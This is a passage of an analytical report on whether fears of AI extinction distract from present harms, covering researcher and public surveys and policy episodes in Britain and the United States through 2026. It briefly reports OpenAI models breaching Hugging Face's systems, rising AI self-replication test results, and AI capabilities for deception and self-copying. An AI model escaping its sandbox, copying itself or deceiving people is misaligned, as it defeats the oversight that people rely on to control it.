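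The 3% figure also depends on how finely the UCL team divided the answers. It had separate categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment. Their shares add up to 12.0%, more than malicious use, but the combined share may be lower because some answers had more than one label. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which can be grouped in the same way. Worries about what people will do with AI therefore remain well ahead, but by about two to one, a smaller margin than "only 3%" suggests.

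### Who answered

Most of the people contacted for each survey did not take part. The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited. The team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts also counted people who answered only one question, but 95% of its participants reached the end of the survey.

Low response rates matter most if people's opinions affect whether they take part. AI Impacts tried to limit this by paying participants and by leaving risk out of the invitation. It also checked the answers of people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%, so the result does not depend on researchers who are preoccupied with extinction. Some critics may still have stayed away because they believe the distraction claim. In 2024 AI Impacts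 asked people who declined to take part for their reasons, and two of the twelve who gave them mentioned effects they expected such surveys to have, including drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% from the AI Impacts participants on a similar question. The wording and the date differed slightly, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who think AI may kill everyone are more likely to attend such an event.

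### How the format changes the result

Suppose ten researchers each rate the seriousness of misinformation at 9 out of 10 and that of extinction at 8. In a survey of ratings, the two dangers would look almost equal. But if the researchers could name only their greatest worry, all ten would choose misinformation, and a journalist could truthfully report that none of them puts extinction first.

The real surveys show much the same effect. For false information and inequality, the first column of figures below gives the share of researchers who thought each warranted substantial or extreme concern. For extinction, it gives the share who put the probability at 10% or more, and that share varied with the wording of the question.

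| Danger | Considered separately, Grace and colleagues | Named as the greatest worry, O'Donovan and colleagues | First figure divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% | 8.8% | 10 |
| Inequality | 71% | 3.8% | 19 |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 41–51% | 3.4% | 12–15 |

Far fewer people choose extinction, false information or inequality when they can name only one danger. The share for extinction falls by a factor of 12 to 15, which lies between the factors for false information and inequality. Only 3.8% of researchers named inequality, yet the ratings show that they don't dismiss it, so the 3.4% figure for extinction doesn't prove that they dismiss extinction. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys reached different people and a probability of 10% is not the same as substantial concern.

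The UCL survey allows a cleaner comparison because the same people answered two kinds of question. When they could choose several items from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, 77% chose misinformation and 65% chose the use of personal data without consent, according to Tech Brew (2025). When they were asked an open question about the one thing that worried them most, 8.8% gave answers about misinformation and 4.0% about privacy. The gap presumably reflects the format of the questions rather than a change in opinion.

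Lists also remind people of dangers they wouldn't have thought of. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It estimates that 9% of the British public would mention AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll that let people choose up to three causes from a list, 17% chose AI. The list nearly doubled AI's share even though people seem to have chosen only about two causes each, while most of those who wrote their own answers gave three. Perhaps people don't think of AI until someone mentions it, or fear the idea will sound silly.

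Extinction doesn't always rank far below other concerns when people answer an open-ended question, because the ranking depends a lot on who is asked. When the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) asked students about their biggest concerns, the figures were 16 for misinformation, 11 for inequality and 9 for extinction.

Surveys with separate ratings for each danger don't make people choose between them, and neither did Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Questions that force a choice test the distraction claim better, but none of these surveys had people divide a sum of money.

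### AGI as something to worry about or aim for

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts whether they agreed with particular arguments. Of the 1,090 people he emailed, 111 (about 10%) replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about 9% were safety researchers. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

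Of these experts, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% (77 + 42 − 100) must therefore have thought both that AGI was too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as an engineered pandemic.

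Critics and defenders of long-range work could therefore both cite this survey fairly. But it included only about ten safety researchers and eighteen people from industry, too few to show much about how these groups differ. Some of the 42% may also have changed their minds since AI began to settle famous mathematical problems.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked its members about AGI as a research goal. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 475 people took part. Asked to choose, 77% preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Most (76%) also thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

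That result could equally reflect a rejection of talk about AGI or a fear of AGI itself. A researcher who thinks AGI is a fantasy would choose the first option, and so would one who thinks it could kill everyone. The question is also about what researchers should try to build, whereas the distraction claim is about which dangers they should study. Someone could oppose building AGI and still want much more research on how to control it.

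### Experts who had to choose three

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used both separate ratings and forced choices with one panel. They surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers after each round and can revise their own. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 20% of them completed the survey. Other participants came through a public form and professional networks.

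The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks might do by 2030, rating only the risks they knew about. On a five-point scale, dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all averaged 3.49. The centralisation of power averaged 3.47 and false information 3.44. Only 0.05 points separate the top five risks, so their order isn't very meaningful.

Everyone then picked the three risks that concerned them most from all 24. If they had picked at random, an average of 12.5% would have chosen each risk. Instead, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power, and 22.1% disinformation. Dangerous capabilities, the category that includes AI able to deceive people or copy itself, tied with the loss of a shared sense of reality at 21.6%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth here but twentieth for severity, so the format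 affected these results too.

The panel evidently thought some of the present harms that critics want to address could become catastrophic, much as Kasirzadeh argues. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. Even with practical precautions, five stayed above 10%, and these included unemployment and inequality, and environmental damage. More than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion would count as a catastrophe, so the term covers events far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

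### Scholars, developers and local officials

In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature and AI ethics about the stories people commonly tell about AI. They conclude in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) that the dominant stories distract and mislead the public, and that those about superintelligence and existential risk may do so even though they are important.

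The scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed were worried mainly about public understanding. They wanted more realistic accounts of what AI could do and how it affected everyday life, including mundane subjects such as gardening and cooking. They criticised overly hopeful stories, such as those in which AI solves intractable political problems, as well as warnings of extinction. Chubb and colleagues asked them how such stories affect the public but did not study the public, so the interviews are evidence of what informed people believe about distraction, but not of whether the stories actually distract the public.

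*Why They're Worried* (2023) reports on interviews with experts who had signed that year's letter calling for a pause. Their fears ranged from the AI of the day to that of the far future, so people who sign warnings don't necessarily worry about the distant future.

In most of these surveys, people who build AI are a small part of the sample. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were somewhat more likely than those elsewhere to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their greatest worry. Almost none named environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers. They were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This counts against the idea that companies spread fear of superintelligence to hide their products' faults, but the people who answer academic surveys seldom write their company's public statements.

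Local officials have more direct influence over how governments use AI. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. They asked about the effects of AI between 2025 and 2050. Most officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and most expected AI to be bad for jobs and equality. They were less sure about its effects on discrimination and on the chance of war between great powers.

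Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose significantly between the two surveys, especially among Republicans, even though warnings of extinction were in the headlines during the second. Support should have fallen if those warnings had made officials give up on ordinary regulation. But ChatGPT also appeared between the surveys, so the warnings may not have contributed to the increase. Majorities also favoured policies on privacy, unemployment caused by AI, and the safety and fairness of deployed systems. However, the officials felt poorly informed and didn't expect to make many decisions about AI in the next few years, so their opinions may have had little effect on what their councils did.

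### What the public wants

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal in the government's approach to AI, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers.

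These ratings don't show which goal people would give up first, but people did not rate every goal as equally important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. "Human control" is also ambiguous, since one person might be thinking of a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, and another of an insurer that lets software reject claims without anyone reading them.

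The same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on the results for Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Extinction was therefore a widespread concern but not the public's main one about AI, even in a month when it dominated the news. "People using AI to harm others" could describe anything from a faked phone call to a biological attack, so it isn't purely a present harm.

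CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found concern about jobs and support for slowing AI down without stopping it. Polls like these give politicians no reason to think voters want them to choose between protecting workers and keeping control of AI.

### Whether one worry goes with another

If people can worry only so much about AI, those who worry most about extinction should worry less than others about jobs or privacy. Researchers can look for this pattern in surveys, but the format of the questions can create or hide it.

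When people may name only three dangers, choosing one leaves less room for the others, so any two will tend to look like competing concerns even if people's feelings about them are unrelated. Separate ratings have the opposite problem, because some people are anxious about everything and others tick "very concerned" for every item. Concerns about two dangers will then appear to be linked even if neither affects the other.

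Rethink Priorities dealt with the first problem by shuffling its data a thousand times. Each shuffle kept the number of causes of extinction each person named and the total for each cause, but removed any real connection between the causes. This showed how strongly two causes would seem to compete by chance. The researchers found no association involving AI that they considered worth emphasising. However, they asked only about causes of extinction, so we can't tell from their data whether people who fear extinction from AI care less about biased software.

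In the UCL survey, 51% of participants agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. They were also more likely to name privacy, by 5% to 2%. Because the question allowed only one main answer, they had to name something else less often, and that was mostly hype (2%, compared with 10%). However, people can believe in AGI without fearing it, and the survey left participants to decide what "AGI" meant.

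In the Associated Press poll, 80% of adults want the government to make human control a high priority and 80% want the same for protecting workers, so at least 60% must want both (80 + 80 − 100). Most Americans therefore don't treat the two as alternatives, though for a smaller group one worry may have replaced the other.

Changes over time could better test whether fear of extinction drives out concern about jobs. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. If this fear drove out concern about jobs, liberals should have become less concerned about jobs relative to conservatives. The Associated Press poll found that similar shares of Democrats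 and Republicans wanted the government to protect workers from AI. Party is only a rough guide to ideology, and without the same question from 2023 we can't tell whether the two groups already differed then. But Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks in general "very serious", by 53% to 29%, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). So the side of American politics where fear of extinction has grown most is also more worried about AI as a whole.

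## Episodes in which the two concerns competed or combined

Voters can ask the government both to protect workers and to keep advanced AI under control without having to choose between them. Governments have less freedom, because a summit has a limited number of sessions, an institute has a fixed budget, and a governor has to sign or veto each bill. In four episodes between 2023 and 2026, people either divided a limited resource between present harms and long-range risks or found a reason to defend action on both.

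### The open letters and the Bletchley summit

On March 28, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would not have affected other AI research or products already on sale, according to *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023). The signatories wrote about nearer dangers as well as distant ones. In the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), they asked whether people should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

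Three days later, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied. They had worked on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models that the letter cited. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), they accused the signatories of addressing "none of the ongoing harms" from AI. They listed worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wrote that it was dangerous for people to distract themselves with a fantasised utopia or apocalypse.

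"None" is an overstatement, since Gebru and colleagues agreed with the letter's call for watermarks, which would help people tell synthetic media from real recordings. Their better complaint was that talk of powerful digital minds overshadowed such proposals. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their systems produce, and they wanted gig workers, artists and others affected by AI to have a say. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

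Public attention was limited, and the letter attracted a great deal of it. Much of that attention would probably have gone to new products otherwise, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 only two weeks earlier. The letter also gave its critics a large audience for their own proposals, but they had to devote much of a short statement to rebutting other people's ideas about the far future.

The Statement on AI Risk followed on May 30. Goudarzi (2023) reported that its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others. Its single sentence was about extinction and did not mention present harms from AI. Altman and Hassabis had not signed the March letter, which asked their companies to stop training larger models. The May statement made no specific demand of them, which fits the company-scrutiny version of the distraction claim. But two weeks earlier,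 Altman had told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most capable models.

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held a summit on AI safety for about 100 participants at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, said the summit would concentrate on misuse, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, and on loss of control. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and existing international efforts, including those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and the G7.

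Only one of the summit's four sessions on risk was about losing control of AI. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants in that session agreed that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. Present dangers came up in the session on AI's effects on society and in part of the session on misuse, where participants thought models already on sale made attacks slightly easier for unskilled people.

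The subjects that AI ethics researchers usually study got less time, with elections, crime, global inequality and civil rights all sharing that one session. Its participants borrowed the language of extinction, calling the harms an "existential threat to democracy", but most of their remedies were ordinary. They wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, and to test models in the settings where people use them.

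The final declaration has a similar imbalance. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of addressing fairness, bias and privacy, and welcomed others' efforts to do so. For frontier AI, they agreed on their own agenda of shared research, safety testing, national policies and further summits.

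Leaving bias to other organisations was reasonable only if those organisations included the countries concerned. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine countries at the summit, including Kenya and Nigeria, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, to which Britain had also referred. Bletchley gave their ministers a rare chance to negotiate about AI with the countries where most large developers are based.

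Britain's own plan for present harms was also limited. In a white paper of March 2023, the government asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles but proposed no new law requiring them to. It published the white paper the day after the pause letter and must have settled the policy earlier, so the alarm about extinction can't explain why the plan was so limited.

Without that spring's warnings, Sunak would probably not have held an AI summit, and the ministers would have spent those two days on other business. Present harms more plausibly lost something smaller, such as a second session on discrimination or jobs, which would have been easy to add once the ministers were at Bletchley. The UKTN commentary *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023) defended the focus on frontier risks, arguing that we should take experts such as Geoffrey Hinton at their word when they warn of danger.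 That is a good reason to hold sessions on frontier risks, but it doesn't explain why almost every other topic had to share a single session.

### How Britain's AI Safety Institute lost bias from its remit

Sunak's government also created the AI Safety Institute, a team of researchers that tests advanced models, sometimes before companies release them. At the launch, officials promised it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. On February 14, 2025, under a new government, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

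The UK AI Safety Institute's staff and their unusual access to unreleased models were scarce resources. The table compares the institute's early testing priorities, set out in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), with the plans announced when it was renamed the AI Security Institute and with its later *Our Research Agenda*.

| Subject | 2023 priorities | After the renaming |
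|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and dangerous science | Yes | Yes, with closer ties to defence bodies |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, under "autonomous systems" |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Yes, under "human influence" |
| Wider effects on society | Yes | Yes, under "societal resilience" |
| Crime | Cybercrime | New team, also covering fraud and child sexual abuse images |
| Privacy | Yes | Not one of the six listed areas |
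| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No |

At the time, some people thought the institute had dropped loss of control as well. Fortune (2025) asked its chair, Ian Hogarth, why it no longer focused on societal risks or on AI getting out of control. The question was understandable, because the press release did not mention loss of control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that dangers might come "from the models themselves" and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. The institute later advertised jobs on teams working to control and align advanced AI. It then reported that models' success rate in its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

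Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change" and that the new name reflected the priorities its staff had always had. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 document, which lists "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" among the things the institute would test for. If it had done little of this testing, the renaming mostly cancelled a promise to do it. The promise still mattered, because university researchers who study discrimination usually can't test a model until it is on sale.

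Concern about long-range risk probably did not cause the UK's AI Security Institute to drop bias from its remit in February 2025. The institute had covered both bias and loss of control for the previous 15 months, and the work it added that month was a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer collaboration with military scientists. The AI Now Institute (2025), a prominent critic of the AI industry, also saw the change as a turn towards defence and national security.

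Relations with the United States may have mattered too. Three days before the announcement, the US vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. Britain then joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. A British government that wanted to please Washington had reason to stop talking about bias and to describe loss of control as a security matter. Because Kyle removed the word "safety", it is difficult to credit the AI safety community with a victory.

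Even if nobody had worried about losing control of AI, the government would probably still have wanted a security body in 2025 and still have left bias out of its work. But a weaker version of the distraction claim still holds. Ministers founded the institute mainly because frontier models alarmed them, so bias was never central to its work and was easy to remove.

Kyle assured Parliament that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance and a competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government had launched the challenge with up to £400,000, compared with an initial £100 million for the institute's predecessor. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan to address the harms the government institute no longer focused on (The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’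 as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

Kyle's old department had been abolished by July 2026. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that the abolition led members of the Lords to demand answers about AI funding and strategy. The institute is now part of the UK Cabinet Office. The assurance about bias depends on whether another ministry has taken over the work.

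### The fight over state laws in the United States

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Lawmakers were fighting over the states' authority to regulate AI. The ban would have weakened protection against both present harms and long-range risks, since a state could have lost the power to enforce a law on hiring software as well as one on frontier models.

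This threat brought the two sides together. Child-safety campaigners, musicians, AI safety groups and 40 state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also opposed it and wanted a national transparency standard for frontier developers instead. Senator Ted Cruz and much of the technology industry supported the ban, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back in their competition with China.

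Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, played a decisive role. She negotiated a five-year ban on state AI regulation with exceptions for artists and children, then decided the exceptions were too weak and helped lead the effort to remove the ban. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The ban would probably have failed even without AI safety groups, because Blackburn objected on behalf of children and musicians. Concern about present harms therefore helped preserve the states' power to regulate frontier models. This is the opposite of what the distraction claim implies, since people worried about long-range risks benefited from the popularity of concern about present harms.

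President Trump's executive order of December 2025 showed how the alliance could be split. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them but spare state protections for children. He also singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination for criticism. An exception of this kind could satisfy people who care mainly about children while leaving laws on both discrimination and frontier models open to being overridden.

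#### California's two laws

California enacted laws on both concerns in the autumn of 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which covers frontier AI, on September 29 and Senate Bill 243, which covers companion chatbots, two weeks later. He had vetoed a stricter frontier AI bill the year before.

| | Frontier models (SB 53) | Companion chatbots (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers of the largest models, with most duties falling on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Operators of chatbots that act as friends or partners |
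| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers | Make clear that the chatbot is AI, have a procedure for suicidal users, remind children every three hours to take a break |
| Who can go to court | The state attorney general | People whom a violation has injured |
| Money at stake | Up to $1 million per violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

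The chatbot law is more than a token measure by O'Sullivan's test, which looks at where governments impose firm duties. A parent can sue under it without waiting for an official to act, whereas only the state can enforce SB 53, the frontier law. Two days after Newsom signed SB 53, California also began enforcing regulations against discrimination by hiring software.

Critics can still point to bills that did not become law. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots and another that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline or fire people. Legislators also put off a broad bill on automated decisions about jobs, housing and health care. If a governor will sign only a few AI bills that the industry dislikes, a frontier law could displace one on present harms.

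As a rough comparison, an earlier version of the bill on automated decisions failed in 2023, when the legislature had no major frontier bill to consider. It failed again in 2024 and stalled in 2025, when the legislature did have one. Competition for time may have hurt the bill in those later years, but it evidently had trouble without that competition. Industry opposition and the cost to public agencies are simpler explanations, and SB 53 was politically easy for Newsom to sign because Anthropic had endorsed it.

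### The alarm of autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) gives a similar number of views, which would mean fewer people if some viewed the posts more than once. Coxon's colleague Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

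These claims were not new. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball wonders why the posts had such an effect and suggests they may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about how fast AI was changing their lives. If he is right, concern about present harms helped make people receptive to Coxon's warning.

#### What the critics objected to

Ball's September column makes the most familiar version of the distraction claim. He argues that fraud, AI-made images of child abuse, copyright breaches and political deepfakes all need urgent legislation. He cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who thinks claims about extinction may create a smokescreen for these harms, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball blames journalists, who he thinks let Coxon and Hubinger make enormous claims without asking how they reached them. He does not accuse Coxon of cynicism.

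Ball and Sinha also object to the way people describe AI. When OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems, many reporters wrote that the models had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the models a route to the internet. Sinha makes a similar complaint about "sandbox breakouts". Gebru and colleagues warned in 2023 that treating a system as an agent takes responsibility away from its builders.

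This is a good argument about wording, but the alarm did not spare the companies from scrutiny. OpenAI commissioned an independent report on the incident, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests while they added safeguards. A company can be negligent and its model can also behave dangerously, and when both happen, an investigator who asks about only one will miss part of what went wrong.

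In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues that belief in superintelligence harms people by changing how companies behave. People who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race, he says, care less about the damage they do along the way. He compares OpenAI's hacking tests to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that one avoids a crash for long enough to win a contest. He admits that OpenAI may also have wanted a good result to impress investors before selling shares to the public.

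Newport's confidence that the companies are nowhere near superintelligence is the weaker part of his case. He dismisses the idea of AI improving itself as an old Silicon Valley trope, yet METR's finding that AI agents had sped up progress inside Anthropic suggests that some of this is already happening. His argument about recklessness doesn't depend on that point. Like Coxon's supporters, he wants the government to intervene, but he expects cyberattacks rather than extinction if it doesn't.

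Marcetic agrees that a future superintelligence deserves concern but thinks people are so fixated on it that they forget present dangers. His best example is from the spring of 2026, when a US military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship and the chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapons parts. According to Jacobin, aircraft had already taken off to help intercept the ship when officials discovered the mistake. Chatbots commonly make this kind of error, but this one could have started a war between nuclear powers. Requiring analysts to check AI-written intelligence would reduce both a present harm and an existential risk.

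#### What governments did in the same weeks

Officials kept acting on present harms during the alarm. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026) that the two largest school districts in the United States had announced limits on students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Both districts would probably have acted similarly without Coxon, because teachers had been complaining about AI-written homework for years. School districts also set their agendas separately from Congress, so their decisions can't show whether federal lawmakers neglected present harms.

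Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The News International reports that the resignation also led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back one bill. Both concerns required legislators' time, and Congress had sometimes used it productively on present harms. In 2025 it passed a law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Finding out whether the September alarm delayed a similar law would require comparing committee schedules before and after Coxon's posts.

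The campaign to slow AI down had begun before he resigned. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Amodei called in September for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

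David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Capture occurs when companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for instance by supporting rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Anthropic could afford evaluators more easily than a small rival. But a power to block training would apply to Anthropic too, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed the September call, so the plan does not obviously favour one leader over the others. Whether it would shut out newcomers depends on how large a model has to be before the rules apply.

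A frontier law's effect on present harms depends largely on which existing rules it would remove. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the bill would have overridden some state laws and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If a final version cancelled state rules on chatbots or hiring software, a measure against long-range risks would directly reduce protection against present harms. A law that overrode only state rules on frontier models would not have this effect.

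Voluntary action can also earn a company more credit than it deserves. Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay may still have been sincere, but it does not replace outside inspection of the next model or the products already on sale.

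### What four cases can and cannot establish

California shows that lawmakers can act on long-range risks without neglecting present harms, but one state can't show how often legislatures manage both. California has a full-time legislature, a large staff and decades of experience with technology companies, and a smaller state might have had to choose.

All four episodes attracted wide attention. Less visible displacement, such as an official giving a discrimination expert's post to a specialist in frontier models, could be common without appearing in cases like these. The episodes are also not independent, since the British institute grew out of the same alarm as the Bletchley summit, and Anthropic was involved in three of the four. All of them took place in Britain or the United States, so they provide little evidence about the European Union, which regulates hiring software and general-purpose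 models in a single law.

Some of the judgements about what would have happened otherwise are also better supported than others. The failure of California's bill on automated decisions in 2023 is a real, if imperfect, comparison. For Bletchley and the British institute, we have to infer ministers' motives from what they published, and politicians rarely publish all their reasons. Early drafts of the summit's agenda, or records of how many of the institute's staff worked on bias before February 2025, could overturn either judgement.
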